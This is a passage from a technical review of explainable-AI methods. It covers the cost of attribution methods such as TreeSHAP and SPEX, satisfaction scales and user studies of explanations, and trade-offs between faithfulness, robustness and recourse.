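TreeSHAP needs no sampling. The set of present features affects a tree's output only by determining which leaves can be reached, so the algorithm can follow the branches and track many sets at once. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D their depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this is about 1.2 million arithmetic steps, and the number of steps doesn't double with each additional feature.

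This doesn't contradict the hardness result for tree ensembles. TreeSHAP explains a score that is the sum of the trees' outputs, so the score's Shapley values are the sums of the individual trees' Shapley values. A classifier then applies a threshold or a vote to the total, and the Shapley values for the resulting class can't be found by adding up those of the trees.

### Trained explainers

Another approach is to do most of the computation in advance. FastSHAP trains a second network to predict Shapley values. Its training objective is KernelSHAP's regression error, so it doesn't need exact Shapley values as training examples. Ra-NEM, the method of Møller and colleagues, similarly trains a network to rank pixels. Once trained, either network explains a new input in a single pass.

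This saves time only if the user needs enough explanations. If training takes 10 hours and each explanation is then 0.65 seconds faster than with RISE, the user saves time overall only after about 55,000 explanations. The training usually has to be repeated for each new model. The faster explanations can also be less accurate, as Ra-NEM's weak result on VGG16 suggests.

### Long inputs to language models

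A review or news article can have hundreds of words, and their effects often depend on one another. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that assign one number to each word give "never" and "fails" positive attributions, which hides that they are positive only in combination. Listing every combination soon becomes infeasible, since 100 words have about 79 million combinations of up to five words. Earlier methods for measuring such interactions could handle only about 20 features.

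SPEX handles about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It works in three steps:

1. It masks selected sets of words and records the model's scores. The sets are chosen so that each important combination leaves its own pattern of rises and falls in the scores.
2. It identifies the combinations from these patterns with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals.
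3. It builds a simple formula from those combinations that predicts the score for any set of masked words.

SPEX calls the model roughly C · 2^b · t · log(n) times, where n is the number of features and the other values are settings. If the settings stay fixed, going from 100 features to 1,000 raises the number of calls by only 50%. However, keeping them fixed is reasonable only if a longer text doesn't have many more important combinations of features. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if too many combinations matter.

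SPEX's formula predicted the model's scores on 10,000 random maskings of each text up to 20% more accurately than methods without interactions. However, SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 features, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). At one second per call, a single explanation would take more than five hours.

ProxySPEX reduces the number of calls to the model by assuming that important combinations of features contain smaller important ones. For example, if "never", "fails" and "impress" matter together, some pairs of them probably matter too. Butler and colleagues found this pattern in more than 80% of cases on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. ProxySPEX masks random sets of features, trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's scores, and extracts the important combinations from the trees.

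ProxySPEX needed about a tenth of the model calls to match SPEX's accuracy, but it was only about 3 times faster on a small language model and 5 times faster on a larger image-and-text model. A count of model calls leaves out the time ProxySPEX spends training its trees. The trees did less well on a function that Butler and colleagues constructed so that its important combinations had no important parts.

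They also compared SPEX and ProxySPEX with a sparse linear fit, which gives each feature one weight and ignores combinations. ProxySPEX predicted the model's scores about 15% to 25% better than the linear fit. With the same limited number of calls, SPEX was no better than the linear fit at finding influential features on three of four datasets. A more elaborate method can therefore give a worse explanation than a simple one if the user can't make enough calls.

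ProxySPEX kept its accuracy on two of the tasks with about 200 combinations. A computer can process that many easily, but they are a lot for a person to read, and Kang and colleagues note that going through interactions by hand can be slow. This would count as a scalability problem under Craven and Shavlik's original definition.

Using larger features reduces computation. For example, treating each sentence as a feature can reduce an input from thousands of words to about 100 sentences, but the explanation then can't show which word in a sentence mattered.

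### Applying a method to a new model design

Methods that need only a model's outputs work on the widest range of models. Kang and colleagues could use SPEX on GPT-4o mini, whose internal workings OpenAI has not released, because they could obtain a score for the answer "true". If the service had returned only text, they would have needed another way to turn answers into numbers.

Methods that use a model's internal workings are often faster but can fail when its design changes. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven vision transformers. Eleven methods ran on all eight models, but attention rollout and AttnLRP were defined only for ViT-B/16, the original vision transformer design.

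Attention rollout follows attention weights through the layers to the class token, an extra element that the original design uses to collect information for its prediction. The six newer transformers have no such token. AttnLRP passes the score backwards through the attention mechanism using rules written for standard attention, and its published software has no rules for the newer variants. Nishankar and colleagues left those results blank rather than use generic rules, because poor scores would not have been a fair test of AttnLRP. A standard software version of layer-wise relevance propagation did not run on any of the eight models.

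A method can also run without producing a usable explanation. On MaxViT-S, a newer transformer, the Grad-CAM variant Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a defined heatmap for 78 of 100 images. To use Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, the user has to take the grid of image patches from an earlier point in the network, because the model predicts from the class token alone and the gradient for the final grid is therefore zero.

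### The cost of evaluation

Testing an explanation often takes more computation than producing it. Computing a full insertion curve for a 224-by-224-pixel image takes 50,176 model calls, or more than 8 minutes at 10 milliseconds per call. Møller and colleagues prove a bound on the error from checking only a random sample of points on the curve. For scores between 0 and 1, about 740 points are enough to estimate the area under the curve to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, which takes about 7 seconds.

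Robustness tests take more computation because they need a new explanation for each altered input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 explanations in their search for the worst nearby input, which would take about 37 minutes per image using occlusion at 11 seconds per explanation. Nishankar and colleagues tried only three altered copies of each image. This made their benchmark practical to run, but the largest change in the explanation among three random copies will usually be smaller than the largest possible change. They also used 20 random feature sets in their faithfulness correlation instead of the default 100.

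Retraining tests such as ROAR, which train a new model without the top-ranked features, are among the tests that require the most computation. Comparing 10 attribution methods at five levels of removal takes 50 training runs, without any repeats to check for random variation. The evaluator also needs an attribution for every training image. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so at the speeds Nishankar and colleagues measured, this step alone would take 7 days with integrated gradients and 163 days with occlusion. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers have applied retraining tests only on a small scale because they require so much computation.

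Studies with people take little computation but a lot of time and money, and researchers may have to exclude many participants, as Lage and colleagues did. Small studies are cheaper but can easily miss real effects. For example, if explanations raise the share of correct answers from 50% to 60%, and each participant gives one answer, a researcher needs about 385 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few researchers could recruit enough radiologists for a study of that size.

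## User satisfaction and what it shows

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system after receiving an explanation. Researchers measure it with interviews and rating questionnaires, as *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes, because only users can report it, unlike tests that time a method or delete pixels. A user can feel satisfied and be wrong about the model, or understand the model well and still dislike the explanation.

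Hoffman and colleagues distinguish satisfaction from the "goodness" of an explanation. Independent researchers judge goodness in advance, outside any situation of use, with a checklist of seven yes-or-no questions. Users judge satisfaction after working with the system. The checklist and the users' questionnaire cover nearly the same points, but the answers can differ. An outside judge might call a two-page explanation of a suspicious payment detailed and complete, while a fraud analyst with one minute per payment finds it useless. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) still treat the two separately in *Measures for explainable AI*, a revised version of the work.

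### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues drew seven attributes of satisfying explanations from the psychological literature and wrote eight statements about them. Users rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), so totals run from 8 to 40.

| Attribute | What the user agrees or disagrees with |
|---|---|
| Understandability | I understand how the tool works |
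| Satisfaction | The explanation is satisfying |
| Sufficiency of detail | It has enough detail |
| Completeness | It seems complete |
| Usefulness | It tells me how to use the tool |
| Usefulness | It helps with my goals |
| Accuracy | It shows me how accurate the tool is |
| Trustworthiness | It lets me judge when to trust the tool |

Some of these statements cover more than a feeling of understanding. An attribution for one loan decision doesn't show how often the model is right, so a careful user should give it a low mark for accuracy even if it explains the decision well.

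To test whether the statements cover the right ground, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers to mark each one as essential, useful or unnecessary. They summarised the answers with the content validity ratio:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of judges and n is the number who approve of the statement. The ratio is 1 if everyone approves and 0 if half do. The average ratio was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the minimum but accept 0.43 as reasonably high agreement. They counted both "essential" and "useful" as approval, while the usual version counts only "essential". Even by this looser standard, a ratio of 0.43 means that more than a quarter of the answers were "not necessary". They dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, because many participants found it confusing.

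Reliability here means that the statements rise and fall together. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for k statements is

α = k/(k − 1) · (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total)

Suppose each of the eight statements has a variance of 1. If the answers are unrelated, the total has a variance of 8 and alpha is 0. If the answers move together enough to raise the total's variance to 32, alpha is 0.86, the value Hoffman and colleagues report. They also report an average correlation of 0.71 between statements, which would normally give an alpha of about 0.95, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Later studies have found the scale less reliable. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for example, reports an alpha of 0.746. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) still uses the scale, with slightly different wording.

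Because a high alpha doesn't show that the statements measure the right thing, Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at one of their institutes rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. Experts wrote the good explanations, and Hoffman's team wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and partly false. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00.

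This is weak evidence. The difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p < 0.08). The printed test statistic of 0.455 would give a p-value of about 0.5, so it is probably a misprint for 4.55. An average of 42.75 is impossible on a scale that ends at 40, which suggests the volunteers used the earlier nine-statement version. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but a test in which eight people compared good explanations with deliberately bad ones can't show that the scale would distinguish LIME's explanations from SHAP's.

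### The System Causability Scale and newer scales

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, adapted the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire that product designers have used since 1986. Their System Causability Scale has ten statements, each with five possible answers. They define causability as how well an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding in a particular setting, so the statements cover the setting as well as the content, such as whether the user could change the level of detail, needed outside references, or received the explanation in time.

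The score is the sum of the ten answers divided by 50. In one example, a doctor rating a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease gave six 5s, one 4 and three 3s, for a total of 43 and a score of 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.20, and a user who answers "neutral" throughout gets 0.60, so the score can't be read as a percentage.

The usability scale mixes favourable and unfavourable statements, such as one calling the system unnecessarily complex. On the causability scale, agreeing with a statement always raises the score. The same has been true of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale since Hoffman and colleagues removed the statement about irrelevant details. Someone who tends to agree with any statement will therefore look satisfied on the last two scales.

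Holzinger and colleagues published the scale without a validation study. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated it into Italian and asked 15 experts which statements were necessary. They removed the statement that most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations, which had a content validity ratio of 0.08. Among the statements they kept, the one with the lowest ratio (0.55) was that explanations helped the user understand causality, the idea behind the scale. With 15 experts the ratio can be 0.47 or 0.60 but nothing in between, so 0.55 can't be exact. If the true value was 0.47, the statement fell below their cut-off of 0.49. Five students then talked through the questions to check that they were clear. Attanasio and Mortezapour did not test whether people give the same answers on another day,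 or whether high scores go with better understanding.

*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) measures something narrower, how predictable a system feels. In the study, 200 participants saw a fictional classifier in five scenarios, which differed in how many predictions participants saw and how random the system was. Participants predicted three outputs before rating twelve candidate statements, six of which were kept. The prediction task was meant to make people engage with the system, but it also allows a comparison between how predictable the system feels and how well people predict it.

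### Whether ratings go with better predictions

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two ways to test it. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

If a test shows participants LIME's explanation for the test input, they can read off the model's output, because the explanation includes a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this in the forward test by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. They also balanced the inputs so that the model was wrong half the time, which kept participants from doing well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the model.

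Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. These were LIME, Anchors, a prototype method that shows a similar training example, a decision-boundary method that shows edits that would change the prediction, and a composite of all four. The students gave 2,166 answers about film reviews and the Adult census data. They made predictions before and after seeing explanations, and rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

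| Method | Rating, reviews | Change in accuracy, reviews | Rating, census | Change in accuracy, census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 points | 5.36 | +11.3 points |
| Anchors | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on the census data was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by type of test instead, the prototype method significantly improved counterfactual predictions, by 9.5 points. That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. All participants first took the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain.

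The composite explanation had the second-highest rating on the census data but almost no effect on accuracy. Across individual answers, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted correctness. On film reviews, one extra rating point was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for the census data was nearly the same. Both ranges include zero, but Hase and Bansal acknowledge that the study was too small to rule out a useful relationship. For example, if accuracy rose by 5 percentage points with each rating point, it would be 20 percentage points higher for an explanation rated 6 than for one rated 2.

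### Whether ratings go with better decisions

People rarely have to predict a model's output in their work. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared this task with making a decision in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its decisions with either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people guessed what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people decided for themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations.

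When people guessed the AI's decision, 62% preferred explanations that showed similar meals over ones that listed ingredients, and accuracy was 64% with both kinds. When people made the decision themselves, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But the lists left them more likely to follow the AI's advice when it was wrong. In those cases, they were right 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar meals.

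Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. Guessing the AI's decision forces people to study the explanation, so they favour the kind that is easier to follow. People making their own decision can skip the explanation, and a list of ingredients may look convincing enough to trust without checking. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations, 8 preferred the similar meals.

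The results undermine ratings less than the paper's title suggests. When the AI's advice was correct, people did slightly better with ingredient lists (81%) than with similar meals (78%), so overall accuracy was close, at about 73% with lists and 74% with similar meals. Ratings did match performance when people who saw explanations were compared with people who saw only the AI's advice. Those who saw explanations trusted the AI more, found it more helpful and were right more often (74% against 68%).

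### Fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts, who review online payments when a model's score is inconclusive. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation listing six features. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree-based models. Half of the payments in the test were fraudulent.

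| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 |

The analysts were most accurate with the data alone. When the score was added, they were faster but no more accurate than chance. Adding explanations restored some of the lost accuracy, but not a statistically significant amount. After each explained payment, the analysts rated the explanation on three five-point questions. They rated TreeInterpreter most favourably, although they were least accurate with it among the three methods. They rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster, and they were slowest with it. The analysts could notice their speed but not their accuracy,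 and their ratings reflected speed better.

LIME's explanations were also repetitive. They drew on only 34 of the 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90% of the explanations. Jesus and colleagues think this is why the analysts liked LIME least.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, payments they had not seen, and a setup closer to their job. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the analysts could pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, and each experimental condition had 500 payments. The main outcome was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, which accounts for the size of each payment and the cost of each kind of error.

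| Information shown | "Sure" of the decision | Rated the information as high quality | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 12% | 43% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 24% | 54% | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 27% | 64% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 36% | 68% | 11.6% |

Explanations made the analysts more confident without improving their decisions. Lost revenue did not differ significantly between showing the explanations and showing the score alone, and the explanations slowed the analysts down. The added confidence also didn't change how often they passed a case to a senior colleague.

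Amarasinghe and colleagues included two controls that earlier work lacked. One showed randomly chosen features, and the other showed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. Losses were 9.0% and 9.7%, about the same as with real explanations, but the analysts rated the information in both controls far lower. They may have recognised relevant features in the real explanations without learning anything new, since the model probably relied on signals they already looked for.

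The ratings also changed between the two experiments, with the same three people liking LIME least in the first and rating it highest in the second. The questions differed, and ratings rose during the second experiment, so the order of the conditions may have affected them. Either way, a ranking of methods based on three people's ratings is not stable.

### Heatmaps and automatic scores

Automatic scores would be a cheaper substitute for user studies if they predicted how much explanations help people. Two large experiments with images tested whether they do.

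Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this twice with new images. A method's utility is the accuracy of people who trained with its heatmaps divided by the accuracy of people who trained without any, so 1 means no benefit.

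| Method | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

In the first task, the model relied on the background, and Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. SmoothGrad and occlusion also helped significantly. Saliency did not, but it was among the best methods for leaves, along with SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. No method helped with foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the model uses, but not which feature of that part. Highlighting the background is enough to reveal that a model uses snow, but highlighting the ears of two similar foxes doesn't reveal which feature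 of the ears matters.

They also compared utility with faithfulness, as measured by deletion curves, and found a weak and possibly negative relationship. The comparison has only 18 points, six of them from a task where no method helped, and deletion scores depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. The result is a good reason not to use deletion scores to predict usefulness, but it doesn't show that users are better off with inaccurate explanations.

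Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 laypeople the more practical task of deciding whether a classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some groups also saw a heatmap, and one saw the three most similar training images with that label. One of the heatmaps came from extremal perturbation, an attribution method that searches for the pixels that best support the label. Another was a salient-object map, which marks whatever stands out in the photograph without using the classifier.

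| Shown in addition | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

A third of these images were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them to fool the classifier. The similar images helped people on ImageNet, but the similar images and extremal perturbation both made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest to match ordinary ImageNet photographs, people with heatmaps did better than people without them, scoring up to 88.8% compared with 84.8%. The salient-object map had a similar benefit, so the heatmaps may have helped by drawing attention to the object rather than by explaining the classifier.

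Scores on the Pointing Game and two other localisation measures hardly predicted whether people judged an image correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. These correlations probably understate the relationship, because as few as two people saw each image with a given heatmap, which makes the accuracy for a single image very noisy.

### Whether satisfaction is worth measuring

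Hoffman and colleagues based their scale on the hypothesis that satisfying explanations help users form an accurate picture of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. The main objection is that people can feel they understand something when they don't. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. For example, people believe they know how everyday devices work until they try to explain one.

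A developer who chooses explanations by how satisfied users feel can end up favouring persuasive explanations over accurate ones. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when misleading explanations hid its bias. Participants would probably also have rated the misleading explanations higher on a satisfaction questionnaire.

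User satisfaction matters because people outside a laboratory can choose whether to read an explanation, and they will not use one they do not want. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people will read it. Asking users can also show why an explanation fails, which a deletion curve cannot. Fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, and that the interface should use the explanations to direct them to the relevant data.

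This reply justifies measuring satisfaction, since dissatisfied users may ignore an accurate explanation. It doesn't justify treating satisfaction as a sign that an explanation works, because satisfied users may believe a false one. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings alongside performance measures, which fits the evidence. Ratings distinguished explanations from no explanation in the nutrition study and real explanations from random ones in the fraud study, but they were much less reliable for choosing among explanations that all looked reasonable.

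These experiments all asked a few questions about trust, preference, confidence or quality instead of using the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Single questions are usually noisier than a full scale, so longer questionnaires may do better. Silva and colleagues tested a 30-question survey on 286 people and found that its scores correlated with performance.

### How often researchers test explanations with people

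*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 mentioned testing with people in their titles or abstracts, in phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Suh and colleagues read these and found that 128 included a human study, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

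The true share is almost certainly higher. Suh and colleagues did not search for "user study", probably the most common name for such work. Their search would also have missed the papers by Buçinca and colleagues and by Jesus and colleagues, whose abstracts contain none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at only 7%. However, their total includes any paper that mentions explainable AI in its title or abstract, even if it proposes no new method. Among the method papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, the share was 22%.

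The 128 studies were often weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they thought the system was explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one.

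## Conflicts between the criteria

Improving an explanation on one criterion can make it worse on another. For example, averaging a gradient over many noisy copies of an input makes the explanation more robust, but with too much noise the average is no longer faithful to the model. Measures of the same criterion can also conflict, as when two measures of faithfulness rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

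### Three measures of faithfulness, three winners

The four-feature model that Shanklin and colleagues constructed scores 20 on the full input and 0 on the baseline. The table gives the results for three attributions. Infidelity is computed by removing one feature at a time, and the other two measures use each attribution's top two features.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
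|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is the best of the three on one measure, which is possible because the measures use scores from different inputs. Infidelity here uses only the inputs with three features present. Sufficiency uses the input with only the top two features, and comprehensiveness uses the input with only the other two.

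When features interact, one of these scores is a poor predictor of the others. Features 3 and 4 can largely substitute for each other, so the pair looks unimportant when the evaluator removes one feature at a time, but it has the highest comprehensiveness.

Without interactions, the conflict would disappear. If the score were a sum of separate contributions, removing the top features would lose their contributions, and keeping only those features would lose all the rest. For any set R of features,

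COMP(R) + SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(b)

The pair with the highest comprehensiveness would then also have the best sufficiency, and a list of the contributions would have an infidelity of 0. In the four-feature model, comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to 33, 28 and 33 instead of 20.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why measures of faithfulness might disagree: researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might measure the same quantity with different errors, or they might fill in the details of an incomplete requirement differently. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the third. All the measures they examine judge an explanation's accuracy by the same standard, the model's scores, so rival ideas of faithfulness don't explain the disagreement. Measurement error can't explain it either, since every value in the table is exact.

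Each measure tests a different claim. Someone could read the explanation (12, 3, 2, 1) as a prediction of four score drops, as a claim that the output depends on features 1 and 2, or as a claim that those two features are enough. The first claim is true of this model and the third is clearly false. More data would not settle which measure is right, so the evaluator has to decide what users will take the explanation to mean.

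This argument is convincing for these three measures, but not every disagreement is a matter of interpretation. If a score falls only because black patches make an image look strange, the evaluator has made an error, however one interprets the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement value may sometimes be a question of measurement.

### Smoothing an explanation

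SmoothGrad can make an explanation both more robust and more faithful, up to a point. For example, a one-feature model with score s = sin(x) + 0.01 sin(100x) combines a slow wave with a small, fast ripple. The ripple changes the score by at most 0.01 in either direction, but its maximum slope equals the wave's, so the gradient, cos(x) + cos(100x), changes rapidly with x. Averaging the gradient over normally distributed input noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the wave's part by e^(−σ²/2) and the ripple's part by e^(−5000σ²).

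| Noise σ | Explanation at x = 0 | Explanation at x = 0.0314 | Predicted rise from 0 to 0.5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 0.03 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The actual rise in the score is 0.48. A little noise removes the ripple, which makes the explanation steadier and its prediction much more accurate. Heavy noise also averages away the wave, so the explanation becomes very robust but nearly useless.

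Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits. As they increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell and then gradually rose. At the moderate radius used in their main experiments, smoothing reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity on digits from 0.86 to 0.23 and reduced its infidelity. They write that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset, but their table includes ties, such as the gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10, which was 1.15 with and without smoothing.

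They also prove two theorems about smoothing, one of which is that a smoothed explanation's max-sensitivity is at most the original explanation's average max-sensitivity over the noisy copies of the input. This is because moving the input moves all the copies by the same amount, and the change in an average can't exceed the average change. The bound requires only that the noise has the same distribution at every input.

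The other theorem limits infidelity:

INFD(smoothed) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average INFD of the original explanation nearby

C₂ is at most 1, and it is small when the errors of nearby explanations cancel. C₁ is small when the model's score drops vary little between nearby inputs relative to the explanations' errors. Averaging cancels some of the errors, but it also applies explanations of neighbouring inputs to x, where the score drops may differ. With C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.5, the smoothed explanation has at most 62.5% of the average infidelity of the nearby explanations. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ up to about 0.71, but the bound's denominator reaches zero at C₁ = 0.25, so the bound works only below that. Heavy smoothing includes more distant inputs, which tends to increase C₁ until the bound no longer applies.

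Tan and Tian (2023), however, prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that SmoothGrad can make an explanation less faithful as it makes it more robust, and they argue that this can happen with any model. The two results are compatible. In the ripple example, the gradient of 2 is the exact slope at x = 0, so any smoothing makes the explanation less accurate about tiny changes, even while it improves predictions of larger ones. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so smoothing doesn't make its explanation less faithful.

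*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) makes a similar argument about the appearance of saliency maps. Gradient maps of ReLU networks look grainy because the networks rely on fine detail. SmoothGrad removes the grain by, in effect, explaining a smoother substitute for the network, so a clean map can hide the network's reliance on fine detail.

Tan and Tian also prove that robust models have robust explanations, so a developer can avoid the trade-off by changing the model. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained to resist altered inputs. The gradient's max-sensitivity was 2.32 for the ordinary network and 0.21 for the robust one, and its infidelity was 2.42 and 0.36. Infidelity also fell, from 0.46 to 0.06, for the attribution optimised to minimise it, so part of the improvement may only reflect that the robust network's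 scores change less when the input changes. An auditor who has to explain a finished model can't use this approach.

An explanation that is much less stable than the model must be unfaithful somewhere, so robustness and faithfulness are not always opposed. Suppose an attribution predicts that removing a patch will lower the score by 10 at one input and by 2 at a neighbouring input, but the actual drops differ by only 1. The two errors must then add up to at least 7, so one of them is at least 3.5. Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. But low infidelity doesn't guarantee robustness. In their ImageNet comparison, the attribution optimised for infidelity had the highest max-sensitivity (1.33).

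### Explanations that point to a useful change

A rejected loan applicant may want an explanation that shows what to change. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call a method recourse sensitive if its attribution points towards a good enough result whenever the user can reach one. They prove that no method can be both recourse sensitive and robust for every model, even if robustness means only that the explanation changes continuously with the input.

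A single feature and the model s = x² are enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose the user can change x by at most 2 and wants to raise the score s by at least 1.

1. If x is below −0.75, only decreasing it works, so the attribution must be negative.
2. If x is above 0.75, only increasing it works, so the attribution must be positive.
3. Between these points, either direction works, but the attribution can't be 0, because 0 doesn't point anywhere.
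4. An attribution that goes from negative to positive without a jump has to pass through 0 between −0.75 and 0.75, which step 3 rules out.

The theorem assumes that the user's benefit depends only on the scores before and after the change, and that some starting score is unsatisfactory while a different score would be good enough. The user must also be free to move along some line longer than the largest single change they can make. Fokkema and colleagues then construct a continuous model along that line for which every attribution method fails one of the two requirements.

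For the function s = x², SmoothGrad returns 2x, which is robust but gives no direction at x = 0. Counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change that achieves the user's goal, always give a useful direction, but a small change in the input can change them abruptly. If a model accepts only points at least 1 away from the origin, a user at (0.01, 0) is told to move by (0.99, 0), and a user at (−0.01, 0) is told to move by (−0.99, 0).

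Fokkema and colleagues also tested a program that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and LIME with its default settings gave every pixel an attribution of 0, although darkening the background would have got the picture accepted.

The theorem doesn't rule out explanations that are both accurate and stable. For the function x², the attribution 2x is the exact slope at every point and changes continuously. Some models also allow attributions that are both robust and useful as advice. If the acceptable inputs form a convex region (one without dents or holes), every user has a single nearest acceptable point, which moves continuously as the input changes. This covers linear classifiers but few others. A method could also avoid the conflict by returning a set of directions, such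 as "increase x or decrease x". When users have to choose between the two properties, Fokkema and colleagues put useful advice ahead of robustness, which seems right for someone who wants to change a decision.

### What an attribution leaves open

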